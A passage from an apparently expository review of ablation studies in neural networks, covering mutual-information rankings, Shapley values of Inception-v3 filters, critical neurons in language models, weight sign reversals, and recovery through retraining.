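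An earlier version of the paper, *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (2018), also compared setting removed units to zero with holding them at their average. Morcos and colleagues had found that using the average did more harm. Amjad and colleagues saw the same in networks trained with dropout, but with weight decay the average sometimes did less harm than zero. Which value did less harm also depended on the layer and the order of removal.

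### Units that are informative only together

A ranking based on single units can completely miss information that units carry only in combination. Amjad and colleagues describe two on-off units and two classes, where an image belongs to the first class if exactly one of the units is on and to the second otherwise. The units together determine the class, but each alone may carry no information about it. A ranking by mutual information would then place both at the bottom, and pruning in that order would remove them first.

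In the first hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network, removing either the most or the least informative units first lowered accuracy more than random removal did, and the decline was almost linear. Amjad and colleagues suspect that this layer's units carry information about the class mainly in combination, while units in deeper layers tend to be redundant.

*Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance* reports the opposite order, with redundancy dominating the first layer and joint information dominating the last. It bases this on O-information, which indicates whether a group's information is mainly redundant or mainly available in combination. The disagreement is unresolved. Amjad and colleagues inferred joint dependence largely from the shape of an ablation curve, which they treat as a source of hypotheses. Partial information decomposition,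 which separates shared information from information that exists only in combination, would test this more directly, but it requires too much computation for wide layers.

### Sufficient sets and breaking sets

Experimenters can also use ranked removal to find how many units in a layer are enough to keep the network working, and how many they must remove before it stops working. A sufficient set is a group of units that preserves accuracy when the rest of the layer is removed. A breaking set is a group whose removal reduces accuracy to about chance, which is 10% for CIFAR-10. If L is the layer, S is sufficient when D(L without S) is close to zero, and B is a breaking set when D(B) is close to the largest possible loss of accuracy.

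Heimersheim and Nanda similarly distinguish components that are sufficient to restore a behaviour from those that are necessary to maintain it, and warn that neither property implies the other. For example, if three units perform the same function, any one of them can be enough to restore the behaviour, but all three must be removed to stop it. If the behaviour depends on a different function from each unit, all three are needed to restore it, but removing any one is enough to stop it.

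| Three units | Smallest sufficient set | Smallest breaking set |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 1 | 3 |
| Separate functions | 3 | 3 |
| Jointly needed | 3 | 1 |

In the second row, a breaking set has to destroy all three functions. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this table for their three logic gates. The smallest set of connections that reproduces a behaviour includes only one input to each OR gate but every input to each AND gate. The smallest set that fully accounts for what the behaviour depends on includes every input to each OR gate but only one input to each AND gate. Both sets include every input to each ADDER gate.

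Amjad and colleagues measured both sizes in CIFAR-10 networks with hidden layers of 250, 500, 250 and 500 units, trained with weight decay. They also tested a funnel-shaped network with layers of 1,000, 750, 500 and 250 units. The numbers are approximate readings from average ablation curves, with units ranked by how informative they were.

| Hidden layer | Units in the layer | Enough to keep accuracy | Removed before classification failed |
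|---|---|---|---|
| Standard design, third | 250 | 70 | 70 |
| Standard design, fourth | 500 | 100 | 250 |
| Funnel, fourth | 250 | 30 | 70 |
| Funnel with dropout, third | 500 | 50 | up to 150 |

In the third layer of the standard design, the same 70 units were both a sufficient set and a breaking set. The other 180 units were mostly inactive and could not classify images without these 70, so they provided no backup. Removing 70 units at random would remove only about 20 of the important ones on average and leave the other 50 in place.

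In the fourth layer, the top 100 units were enough to keep full accuracy, but the network could still classify images without them. It lost that ability only after about 250 units were removed. The units ranked 101 to 250 must therefore provide some backup for the first 100. That backup may be incomplete, because accuracy may have fallen a lot before the network stopped working.

The sufficient sets were similar in size, at 28% of the third layer and 20% of the fourth, but the layers differed in their surplus units. Most of the surplus in the third layer was idle and would offer no protection if the active units were lost, while part of the surplus in the fourth layer could take over. The size of the breaking set shows this difference, which can't be seen from the sufficient sets alone.

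Neither pattern shows how the units inside a set work together. A ranking by mutual information gives two copies of a unit the same high score and keeps both, so the 70 units could include duplicates, and fewer than 70 would then be enough. If some of the units are needed jointly, removing far fewer than 70 might break the network. The numbers from a ranking are therefore upper limits on the size of the smallest possible sets. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) note in *Frivolous Units*, the later version of their paper on removable and repeated units, that finding the largest removable set is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

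Researchers can test every combination of neurons when the group is very small. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports a test of all 64 subsets of six neurons that a language model uses in connection with the word "an" and words beginning with a vowel. The researchers switched off the other neurons of the same type in the six layers that contain them, except for some that are always active, and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones. The distance was 4.56 with none of the six neurons and 0.06 with all of them. One neuron alone reduced it to 0.68, and adding a particular second neuron reduced it to 0.07. Several other neurons worked nearly as well in the second neuron's place. Testing every subset of the 20 units in the first layer of the digit classifier would take about a million tests, and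 doing so for a layer of 250 units would be impossible.

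## Thirty filters that Inception-v3 cannot do without

Inception-v3 has too many filters to test every group of them, so Ghorbani and Zou used random sampling to estimate each filter's Shapley value, a score Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players.

### An average over all orders

Suppose someone builds up the network by switching on its filters one at a time. Accuracy changes as each filter joins, by an amount that depends on which filters are already on. A filter's Shapley value is this change averaged over every possible order:

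φ<sub>i</sub> = average over all orders of [V(S with i) − V(S)],

where V is accuracy and S is the set of filters that come before filter i.

For example, suppose a network of three units works only if unit A is on together with at least one of B and C. When the units are added one at a time, A makes the network work whenever it is not first, which happens in four of the six orders, so its value is 4/6. B does so only in the order A, B, C, and C only in the order A, C, B, so each has a value of 1/6. Removing each unit separately from the intact network would give A a damage of 1 and both B and C a damage of 0, although the network needs one of the two.

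The three values add up to 1, the performance of the whole network. This is the only way to divide the total that meets all of Ghorbani and Zou's conditions: a filter that never changes performance gets zero, interchangeable filters get equal shares, and a filter's scores on two performance measures add up to its score on their sum.

No computer could try every order in which 17,216 filters can be switched off, so the researchers sampled orders at random. For each one, they started with the complete network and switched filters off one by one, recording how much accuracy on a batch of 128 images fell at each step. The average drop from switching off a filter, taken over many orders, estimates its Shapley value.

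They also stopped going through each order early, because Inception-v3 barely works after losing a random 10% or so of its filters, and switching off more makes little difference. Counting the later changes as zero saved more than 90% of the computation for each order.

Ghorbani and Zou further reduced the number of samples by treating the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler looks for the best-paying slot machines without wasting money on the others. They wanted to find only the 100 highest-scoring filters. They kept a range of plausible values for each filter, which narrowed as they collected samples, and stopped sampling a filter once its range was clearly above or below the 100th-highest value. On SqueezeNet, a network with 2,976 filters that they had trained to classify faces by gender, the method needed only 8.7% as many samples as plain sampling and produced nearly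 the same ranking (rank correlation 0.988).

For Inception-v3, the whole procedure used 3,000 orders and took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each.

### What happened when the top filters were removed

| Filters removed | Accuracy of Inception-v3 |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| 20 at random | 74% |
| Top 10 | 38% |
| Top 20 | 8% |
| Top 30 | About chance |

The researchers calculated the scores on 25,000 images and measured these losses on another 25,000, so the result does not come from choosing filters to suit the test images.

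Removing the first ten filters cut the network's accuracy by about half. Removing the next ten, which had lower scores, eliminated almost four fifths of the remaining accuracy. Losing a filter seems to matter more when other important filters are already missing. Unrelated filters can produce this pattern if they all contribute to the correct class's lead over other classes, so the filters need not be backups for one another.

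Ghorbani and Zou compared their ranking with one based on neuron conductance, which uses gradients to estimate how much of the input's influence passes through each filter. With that ranking, they had to remove about twice as many filters to bring accuracy down to chance.

The 100 highest-scoring filters were spread over many layers, with more in the early ones. To see what they detect, the researchers took the top filter in each of seven layers and looked at the images that activated it most strongly. In early layers, these filters distinguished white from black and vertical stripes from smooth surfaces. Deeper ones responded to how colourful or crowded a picture was. These descriptions are the researchers' interpretations of a few images, but none of the features is specific to one class.

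The filters that mattered most for a single class were mainly in the deeper layers. To find them, Ghorbani and Zou used accuracy on one class as the performance measure and excluded the fifth of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. Removing the 40 highest-scoring filters for zebras, carousels, police vans or dumbbells sharply reduced recognition of that class and left overall accuracy intact. One of the zebra filters detected diagonal stripes. One of the dumbbell filters responded to people with visible arms, who often appear in pictures of dumbbells. For carousels, removing ten filters lowered accuracy to 20%, or five of the 25 test images.

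Which filters matter most depends on how performance is measured. In SqueezeNet, some filters had negative values because they tended to lower accuracy on a set of faces balanced by gender and race. Removing the most harmful ones raised accuracy on Black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9%. Filters in Inception-v3 were also scored by how much they helped an attacker who had altered images to mislead the network. Removing the top 16 cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1% and lowered ordinary accuracy to 67%. An attacker who knew about the change could still design a new attack. The scores for attacks and for ordinary accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.3.

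Dropout reduced the dependence on a few filters but did not remove it. A SqueezeNet trained with half of its filters switched off at each step tolerated the loss of high-scoring filters better than the ordinary version. It could also lose almost half of its filters if the lowest-scoring ones were removed first. Removing its 30 highest-scoring filters, about 1% of the total, still destroyed its performance.

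### Why 20 random filters miss them

The chance that a random draw of 20 filters contains at least one of the top 30 is about

1 − (1 − 30/17,216)<sup>20</sup> = 3.4%.

More than 96% of random draws therefore leave all 30 filters in place. A draw that includes any of them usually includes only one, and the chance of including two or more is about 0.06%. Removing the top ten filters together lowers accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points per filter. If removing one alone had about the same effect, these filters would lower the average accuracy over many random draws by only about 0.1 points. An experimenter would have to remove about 400 random filters to have an even chance of including at least one of the 30.

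The calculation explains how random draws avoid the critical filters, but accuracy stays flat only if the network can also work without the 20 filters that are removed. Ghorbani and Zou, however, removed filters in 100 random orders and found that losing around 10%, or about 1,700 filters, was enough to break Inception-v3. On average, a group that size includes three of the top 30. The network kept 38% accuracy without its entire top ten, so losing three critical filters cannot explain the collapse. Many of the other filters must matter too, even though the network can spare any typical 20 of them.

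### Possible reasons for the damage

The critical filters must serve many classes. Losing one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes entirely lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 points, so removing 20 filters that each served one class could lower it by at most 2 points. Removing the top 20 lowers it by 66 points, eliminating 89% of the network's correct answers. This fits with what the filters respond to, since contrast and texture help in recognising almost anything.

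In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues found that training can concentrate general functions in a few units. They calculated Shapley values in fully connected networks with 200 hidden neurons, trained on handwritten digits. When training penalised large weights, a few neurons contributed to many digits and most contributed almost nothing. Removing the 40 that contributed most reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 160 had no effect. Without the penalty, removing the top 40 left accuracy at 50%. Weight decay, which also penalises large weights, had a similar effect in the addition networks of Sager and colleagues.

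A filter that is useful to many classes is not necessarily critical, however, because another filter might be able to do the same job. Such a substitute is less likely in a narrow layer. Inception-v3's first two layers have only 32 filters each, and all information about an image has to pass through them. Only about one in 14 random draws of 20 filters includes any from these two layers. The random filters were not chosen to match the layers of the critical ones, so some of the contrast between the two groups may be due to their layers.

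Biswas (2026), in *Input-Layer Starvation*, directly tested the effect of a narrow first layer in a small convolutional network that classifies internet traffic into 34 types. The first layer has 64 filters with three weights each, or 192 weights in total. Removing the smallest 80% of the weights in every layer left the first layer with 38 weights, and 46% of its filters had none. Even after further training, the average F1 score per class, which counts both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.542 to 0.271. When Biswas left the first layer intact and pruned the other layers in the same way, the score fell by only 0.013. This is strong evidence that pruning the narrow layer caused the collapse in that network, though the experiment removed individual weights rather than chosen filters.

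Damage can also grow as it passes through later layers. Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning*, describe how this happens when a network loses many weights at once. Each layer's outputs then vary less from image to image, and the next layer receives this weaker variation and reduces it further. If each of 25 layers keeps 90% of the variance it would otherwise have had, the last layer is left with

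0.9<sup>25</sup> = 7%.

The final layers then produce nearly the same output for every image. Ghorbani and Zou held each removed filter at its average output, but this does not prevent the problem, because a constant output has no variance.

Another possibility is that later layers fail because they receive inputs unlike any in training. This is easy to test in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's output using a stored average and spread that no longer fit once parts of the network are missing. Saikumar and Varghese removed the smallest 80% of the weights from ResNet-152, and its ImageNet accuracy fell below 1%. Re-estimating the stored values, without changing any trained weight, raised accuracy to 68.2%. In Biswas's network, the same method reduced the loss in F1 score from 0.271 to 0.039.

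Most of the damage in these two cases therefore came from a mismatch that could be corrected, and the remaining weights still held enough information for the task. We cannot assume the same of the 30 filters in Inception-v3, because Saikumar and Varghese removed the weights that seemed least important, whereas Ghorbani and Zou removed the filters that seemed most important. Ghorbani and Zou also held those filters at their averages, which avoids part of the mismatch.

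The evidence from Inception-v3 best supports the explanation that the filters compute general features. The other explanations rest on experiments with different networks. A useful test would be to remove the 30 filters and re-estimate the normalisation values. If accuracy recovered, the later layers would mainly have suffered from unfamiliar inputs. Otherwise, the network would probably lack features it needs. None of these recent convolutional studies repeats the 30-filter experiment. Saikumar and Varghese removed weights in bulk, as did Biswas, and Chen and colleagues zeroed single weights in LeNet, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50.

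### Equal scores for opposite arrangements

Duplicates and jointly needed units both have a Shapley value of ½, although their interactions are +1 and −1. Two units can be added in only two orders. A duplicate adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, and a jointly needed unit does the reverse, so both average ½.

Mages and Rohner (2024), in *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality*, give a general form of this result for two elements:

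value = own contribution + ½ × redundancy + ½ × synergy.

Synergy is another name for joint dependence. Redundancy and synergy enter the formula in the same way, so the total does not show how much of each there is. The interaction separates them, although *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025) measures gains instead of damage, so it counts redundancy as negative.

The tie holds for a network of only the two units. In a network like Inception-v3, duplicates probably score much lower than jointly needed filters. As a rough model, suppose the network works until a random 10% of its filters are gone and then fails completely. Removing a filter that has a duplicate does harm only if the duplicate is already gone and the network still works. Both filters must come in the first 10% of the removal order, with the duplicate first, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 / 2 =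 0.5%. Removing a jointly needed filter does harm if it comes in the first 10% and before its partner, which has a probability of 9.5%.

| Arrangement of two filters | Interaction | Value of each, no other units | Value of each, network fails at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | +1 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Separate functions | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Jointly needed | −1 | 0.5 | 0.095 |

In this model, a jointly needed filter scores 19 times as high as a duplicate, even though losing both filters of a pair does the same damage in either case. If Inception-v3 behaves at all like this, most of its 30 critical filters have no full backup, and a group of filters that back one another up could be just as important without appearing in the ranking. Other uses of the score have the same problem, including that in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026), which ranks the neurons of networks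 that learn several tasks.

### Is there a smaller damaging set?

As with any ranking, the top 30 filters give only an upper limit on the size of the smallest group that would break Inception-v3. Kępczyński and Skibski (2025), in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, illustrate the problem with a four-player example. A and B together produce one unit of a good, C and D together produce another, and no player produces anything without their partner. All four have a Shapley value of ½. Removing A and B reduces output by one unit, while removing A and C reduces it by two, so we can't tell from the individual scores which pair's removal does more damage.

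The same could happen among the 30 filters. If the network needs two of them together, removing the second does little further damage once the first is gone, and removing a lower-scoring filter instead could do more harm.

Kępczyński and Skibski propose removing a group's members one at a time, recalculating the scores after each removal, and valuing the group at the sum of the scores its members had when they were removed. If two units are duplicates, the first scores ½ and the second, now indispensable, scores 1, so the pair's value is 1.5. The value is 1 for two units with separate functions worth ½ each, and ½ for two units that are needed jointly, because the second is useless once the first is gone. This method distinguishes all three arrangements, but for Inception-v3 it would mean repeating a 21-hour calculation after every removal.

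Ghorbani and Zou's ranking finds a smaller damaging set of filters than neuron conductance, another good method, does. The smallest possible set is still unknown, and a better search might well find 20 or fewer filters whose removal reduces accuracy to chance.

### Three neurons in a language model

Qin, Yu and colleagues reported even smaller critical subsets in language models in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (October 2025). They added random noise to a short text 100 times and ranked neurons by how much their output changed. They then set the top-ranked neurons to zero one by one until perplexity rose at least tenfold.

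Removing three neurons from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters, raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.2 to about 22,400 and reduced its scores on seven benchmarks to zero. The abstract mentions an increase of up to 20 orders of magnitude in connection with a model of this size, but that figure comes from the much smaller Gemma-7B. Across 21 models, the number of neurons needed to cause this kind of failure ranged from 3 to 45. Removing up to 1,000 random neurons from three of the largest models raised perplexity only gradually.

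The critical neurons were mostly in the first and last layers and tended to be in the down-projection, which compresses a layer's expanded signal back to its normal size. Qin and colleagues think this compression creates a bottleneck, much like a narrow layer in a convolutional network.

They also removed every possible combination of the four critical neurons in two smaller models.

| Neurons removed | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B |
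|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.5 or less | 13.7 or less |
| Any two | 19.7 or less | 14.2 or less |
| Any three | 24.9 or less | 30.2 or less |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

The table shows that any one of the four neurons is enough to prevent a collapse, so they are much closer to backups for one another than to the tightly coupled circuit Qin and colleagues describe. If each neuron depended on the others, losing any one of them should break the model. Inception-v3, by contrast, lost half of its accuracy when the first ten filters were removed and most of the rest when the next ten were.

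The full set of combinations also shows that no smaller group within the four causes the collapse, but it does not rule out that three neurons elsewhere in the model could.

The role of these neurons is less clear. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Qin and colleagues multiplied the outputs of seven critical neurons by different factors. Perplexity was 5.5 in the intact model, 6.1 when the outputs were halved, and 25.8 when their sign was reversed, but it rose to 3.9 million when they were set to zero. Reversing an output moves it further from its normal value than setting it to zero does, so the size of the change can't explain the collapse. The model seems to need a large signal from these neurons, and the sign of that signal matters much less. The signal could be nearly the same for every text. Holding the neurons at their average outputs, as Ghorbani and Zou did with filters, would show whether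 the model needs the information in the signal or only a large constant, but Qin and colleagues did not report this test.

They found the same critical neurons with 16 texts in five languages, and removing these neurons also ruined the performance of related versions of the same models. They take this as evidence that the dependence comes from the architecture. However, the related versions include base models and models fine-tuned from them, which share most of what they learned. The result therefore shows that fine-tuning does not remove the dependence, but the original training could still have created it.

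Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2025), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, found a similar weakness in models that describe images. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, removing just four down-projection neurons from the part that produces language made the output meaningless. The same four neurons, two near the beginning and two near the end, were critical for all ten kinds of object tested. Removing the same number of random neurons had a negligible effect. In the part that processes images, the descriptions stopped matching the pictures only after 17% to 30% of the neurons were removed, and even then perplexity rose only a few-fold.

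They suggest that errors build up as the model writes, since each new word depends on the words before it. This would be an additional way for damage to grow, absent in an image classifier because it gives its answer in one pass. Their experiments do not test this explanation separately.

A second model, InstructBLIP, needed at least 1,000 removals, and for pictures of trains it needed 14,400. Lu and colleagues conclude that InstructBLIP is more robust, but they ranked its neurons by activity multiplied by a gradient and LLaVA's by activity alone. They also removed InstructBLIP's neurons in steps of 100. Both models are built around versions of the same language model, Vicuna, so this large difference may come as much from the search as from the models. They acknowledge that their method does not guarantee finding the smallest possible set, so InstructBLIP could also have a handful of critical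 neurons.

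## A few weights with the wrong sign in 48 image classifiers

Galil and colleagues reversed the signs of a few individual weights and caused collapses as severe as those described so far, which followed the removal of whole units. They tested 48 networks trained on ImageNet, 43 convolutional networks and five vision transformers, and reported each drop in accuracy as a share of the network's original accuracy.

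Reversing the signs of two weights in ResNet-50 reduced its accuracy from 80.4% to about 0.2%, a relative drop of 99.8%. Reversing only one of them caused a 99.4% drop. After ten reversals, most of the 48 networks had lost more than 60% of their accuracy. A few lost much less, including ResNet-152 (32%) and EfficientNet-B7 (about a quarter). Larger networks were not consistently more robust than smaller ones.

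The damage depends heavily on how the experimenter chooses the weights. The researchers ranked weights in the early layers by size and, in a refined version, also by an estimate of each weight's influence on the network's outputs. The ResNet-50 result comes from the refined ranking; flipping the signs of two weights chosen by size alone reduced the network's accuracy by only 6.6%.

Some of the individual figures are questionable. For ten weights chosen by size in ResNet-50, one of the paper's tables gives an accuracy loss of 51.9% and another gives 99.7%. With the refined ranking, EfficientNet-B4 lost 99.9% of its accuracy after seven sign reversals but only 9.2% after eight. The overall pattern is more reliable because it appears in dozens of networks.

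### Why random reversals usually do little

In many of the networks, reversing the signs of up to 100,000 random weights did not consistently reduce accuracy. That is about 0.4% of ResNet-50's 25 million weights, so a random draw of this size has about a 0.4% chance of including the one weight whose sign reversal almost destroys the network.

The same arithmetic limits how many such weights there can be. If a network of this size had 170 of them, half of all random draws of 100,000 weights would include at least one. A network that reliably tolerates 100,000 random reversals therefore has far fewer than 170.

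But 16 of the networks lost at least half of their accuracy under 100,000 random sign reversals. That many reversals do much more damage to a small network because they change a larger share of its weights, about 3% in MobileNet-V2.

### Why errors in early layers do more harm

In most of the networks, the largest weights are in the early layers, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a weight's size from that of its position. ShuffleNetV2, a small convolutional network, is a useful exception because its largest weights are in later layers. The table shows the share of its accuracy that ShuffleNetV2 lost when the researchers reversed the signs of the largest weights within a given range of layers.

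| Layers searched | One reversal | Two reversals | Five reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer only | 59.5% | 53.7% | 88.5% |
| First two | 93.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| First ten | 93.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| All layers | 0.13% | 0.15% | 0.39% |
| Last ten | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

Searching all layers finds the largest weights in the whole network, but reversing the signs of five of them barely changed accuracy. Reversing the sign of a smaller weight near the input reduced accuracy by 93.9%. That weight must be in the second layer, because adding that layer to the search increased the accuracy loss from 59.5% to 93.9%, and adding eight more layers made no difference.

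The horizontal edge detector described earlier shows how one early weight can do so much damage. Reversing that weight's sign makes the detector output a strong edge signal for blank sky or a plain wall. The error affects the whole feature map, which is normally part of the input to every filter in the next layer, and later layers build on those filters' outputs.

A weight in the final layer, by contrast, connects one unit to one class. Reversing its sign changes only that class's score, and there is no later layer to amplify the error.

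Later work supports the pattern, with exceptions. In *SANAI*, Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) introduced random errors into one layer at a time. In every network they studied, a few early or narrow layers, which held few of the weights, were fragile, while the large late layers were robust. In *RAPID-DNN*, Debnath, Guha and colleagues (2026) also found a few very sensitive layers in each of five convolutional networks, but their position varied with the architecture and did not depend on depth alone.

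Qwen3-4B, one of the three language models that Galil and colleagues tested, did not fit the pattern either. Reversing the signs of 28 weights in its first five blocks of layers cut its accuracy by 95%, but four were enough when the search covered all layers. Early layers are therefore a good place to look for sensitive weights in an image classifier, but this does not hold for every network.

### Two errors in one filter can cancel

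Reversing a second weight in the same filter sometimes repairs part of the damage. If the weights w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub> multiply the inputs x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, reversing both changes the filter's output by

−2(w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub>).

The two terms partly cancel when the weights have opposite signs and the inputs are similar. Both conditions are common in early layers, because edge detectors have positive weights on one side and negative on the other, and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness. Suppose the weights are equal in size but opposite in sign, and the two inputs vary equally around zero with a correlation of 0.9. Reversing both signs then produces a fifth of the average squared error that reversing one does.

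In the edge detector, reversing the +2 as well as the −2 brings the output on a uniform patch back to zero. But the output at a straight horizontal edge is now zero too, so the filter still does not work properly. It no longer produces a false signal and is almost silent, like an ablated unit.

Galil and colleagues measured this effect in whole networks. MobileNetV3-Large lost 81.3% of its accuracy after two sign reversals. Adding a third in an already damaged filter reduced the loss to 47.0%, whereas adding it in a different filter raised the loss to 94.0%. They therefore reversed the sign of at most one weight per filter in their main experiments on convolutional networks.

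### A wrong signal and a missing signal

A collapse after a sign reversal does not show that the network needed the weight, because the false signal alone could have caused it. Even on paper, reversing a weight should do more harm than removing it. Galil and colleagues use a standard approximation for small changes to a trained network, in which changing a weight by Δ raises the loss by

½hΔ²,

where h measures how sharply the loss curves upward as that weight moves away from its trained value. Setting a weight w to zero changes it by −w and raises the loss by ½hw². Reversing it changes it by −2w and raises the loss by 2hw², or four times as much. The approximation breaks down for changes large enough to ruin a network, so the factor of four is only a rough guide.

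In *RADAR*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) tested a ResNet-18 first with wrong weights and then with missing ones. They stored its weights as whole numbers between −128 and 127 and corrupted ten chosen weights. Most of these changed from small values to large ones with the opposite sign, such as from −10 to 118. ImageNet accuracy fell from 69.8% to 0.18%.

An automatic check then looked for groups of weights containing an error and set every weight in those groups to zero. Accuracy recovered to 66.3% with groups of 128 weights and to 60.7% with groups of 512. The network was far more accurate with up to 1,280 or even 5,120 weights set to zero than with ten wrong weights. The check sometimes missed an error, so the zeroed weights may not account for all of the remaining loss in accuracy.

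This is strong evidence that a wrong value for a weight can badly damage a network that would work well without that weight. It applies less directly to the two weights in ResNet-50, because Galil and colleagues favoured large weights, which a network is more likely to need. They did not report the effect of setting the same weights to zero, which would show how much of the 99.8% loss came from the wrong signs rather than from losing the weights' normal contribution.

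*Sign Lock-In* (2026) reports that most weights keep the sign they randomly received before training. These initial signs contain no information about the images, but the other weights adapt to them during training, so reversing one later can still disrupt the network. Such disruption therefore doesn't show that the network learned the sign.

### Protecting the most sensitive weights

If only a few weights do serious damage when their signs are wrong, protecting those few should be enough. Galil and colleagues tested this on the 16 networks that had lost at least half of their accuracy to random sign reversals. They protected between 1% and 20% of the weights and again reversed 100,000 at random. Protecting the largest weights greatly reduced the damage, even when the protected share was small. Protecting a random 20% barely helped, as expected, because it leaves four fifths of the sensitive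 weights exposed.

They also tested protection against a different method, which uses gradients to search for the most damaging weight changes. The table shows the average share of accuracy lost when this method could make up to ten changes.

| Network | No protection | About 0.001% of weights protected | About 1% protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.9% | 58.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.9% | 39.1% | 1.3% |
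| MobileNet-V2 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 44.3% |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 82.3% | 40.5% | 0.2% |

The researchers used their own ranking to choose which weights to protect, while the other method chose which to corrupt. The two methods evidently pick out many of the same weights, which suggests that the sensitivity is a property of the networks rather than a product of one ranking. MobileNet-V2 remained vulnerable, however. Protecting 0.001% of its weights covers only about 30, and even protecting 1% left it with a large loss.

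### Reversing the outputs of units

In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the signs of unit outputs instead of the signs of weights. They split each output into a sign and a magnitude, then disturbed one while preserving the other. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a fully connected network for photographs of house numbers. They trained each network with four activation functions, which, like ReLU, convert a unit's weighted sum into its output.

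Reversing the signs of a random 20% of the outputs in every hidden layer reduced accuracy to about 10%, roughly chance, in all eight cases. Replacing every output's magnitude with a random number but keeping its sign reduced accuracy far less. ResNet-18 still classified 93% to 95% of images correctly. The fully connected network lost only about 2 points with tanh, an activation function that treats positive and negative sums symmetrically, but 32 to 36 points with the other three activation functions.

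The comparison is biased in favour of random magnitudes, because the researchers restored the original signs at every layer after randomising the magnitudes. Wrong magnitudes therefore could not cause wrong signs in later layers, whereas reversed signs could disturb every later layer. The result shows that the signs contain nearly all the information ResNet-18 needs to classify these images, but not that the network would still classify them accurately with random magnitudes if the signs were not restored.

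A collapse at 20% may seem to conflict with the finding that many networks tolerate 100,000 random reversals. But those reversals changed weights, and a unit's output depends on the sum of many weighted inputs, so one wrong weight rarely changes its sign. As a rough model, suppose a unit has many inputs that contribute independently and about equally. If a random share p of its weights changes sign, the probability that the sum changes sign is about

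arccos(1 − 2p) / π.

| Share of weights reversed | Share of sums that change sign in one layer |
|---|---|
| 0.4% (100,000 weights in ResNet-50) | 4% |
| 3% (100,000 weights in MobileNet-V2) | 11% |
| 10% | 20% |

In this model, changing 20% of the signs requires reversing about 10% of the weights, roughly 25 times the 100,000 reversals in ResNet-50. The signs that change also mostly belong to sums close to zero, which have little effect on the next layer, whereas Göring and colleagues reversed large and small outputs alike. The model leaves out the errors that build up from layer to layer, but it still explains why the two results are compatible, and why the same number of reversals could be harmless in a large network and destructive in a small one.

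Weight signs can also carry much of what a network learns. In the 2020 paper *Training highly effective connectivities within neural networks with randomly initialized, fixed weights*, networks that kept their random weight sizes and learned only the signs did at least as well as ordinary networks.

How well a network performs with only the signs of its weights depends on the task. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) trained small fully connected networks to distinguish two kinds of image, then replaced every weight with +1 or −1 according to its sign. A network trained on the digits 0 and 7 remained fairly accurate, but the accuracy of one trained on 7 and 9, which look more alike, fell to chance. The second network had therefore also depended on the sizes of its weights.

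## Removing filters or large weights and then retraining

Most of the ablation experiments so far tested a network immediately after the damage. Recovery training adds a second measurement, after the damaged network has trained further with the removed parts still at zero. The immediate damage from removing a set S of units or weights is D(S), as before. With V for accuracy and N for the complete network, the lasting damage is

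V(N) − V(N without S, after retraining).

The damage measured right after removing a set S of filters or weights shows how much the trained network was using S, while the damage that remains after retraining shows what the rest of the network could not relearn in the training it received.

Removing one of two duplicate filters doesn't lower accuracy, either immediately or after retraining. If only one filter detects a certain edge, removing it causes a large immediate drop in accuracy, but accuracy recovers fully if a neighbouring filter learns to detect that edge during retraining. We therefore can't tell from accuracy after retraining whether a function had a backup or the network had to relearn it.

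### Two sensitive layers in VGG-19

In a 2019 study, Meyes and colleagues made both measurements on a VGG-19 network with batch normalisation, already trained on ImageNet. They removed up to 25% of the filters in one convolutional layer at a time. Each group they removed consisted of one filter and those with the most similar weights. Such groups are more likely than random ones to contain all the near-copies of a filter.

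Two of the 16 convolutional layers, the 11th and 15th, were far more sensitive than the rest, especially when the researchers removed only 10% of the filters. Each has 512 filters. The paper calls them layers 33 and 46 because its numbering includes the steps between convolutions. In the 13th convolutional layer, removing 25% of the filters did hardly more damage than removing 10%. Meyes and colleagues suggest that the network has no backup elsewhere for the features in the two sensitive layers, but they did not test this.

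They then retrained the network after removing 25% of the filters in one of these two layers. They froze the layers nearer the input, so that only the damaged layer and later ones could adapt. In five damaged copies of the network per layer, one pass through the training images brought top-5 accuracy (the share of images with the right class among the five highest scores) to within 1 point of the original. Further passes added little. In the 15th layer, the initial loss of accuracy varied by up to 30 points between copies, but all of them recovered about equally well.

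In a second experiment, on one copy per layer, they alternated removal and retraining. Each round removed a random 25% of the layer's filters, including some that were already gone. About six such rounds leave

0.75<sup>6</sup> = 18%

of the filters. By the end, about 80% of the layer was missing, and retrained accuracy was still within 4 points of the original.

### Why recovery is not proof of redundancy

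Accuracy dropped when the filters were removed, so the remaining filters could not yet replace them. It recovered only after retraining on the 1.2 million labelled images had adjusted the network's weights.
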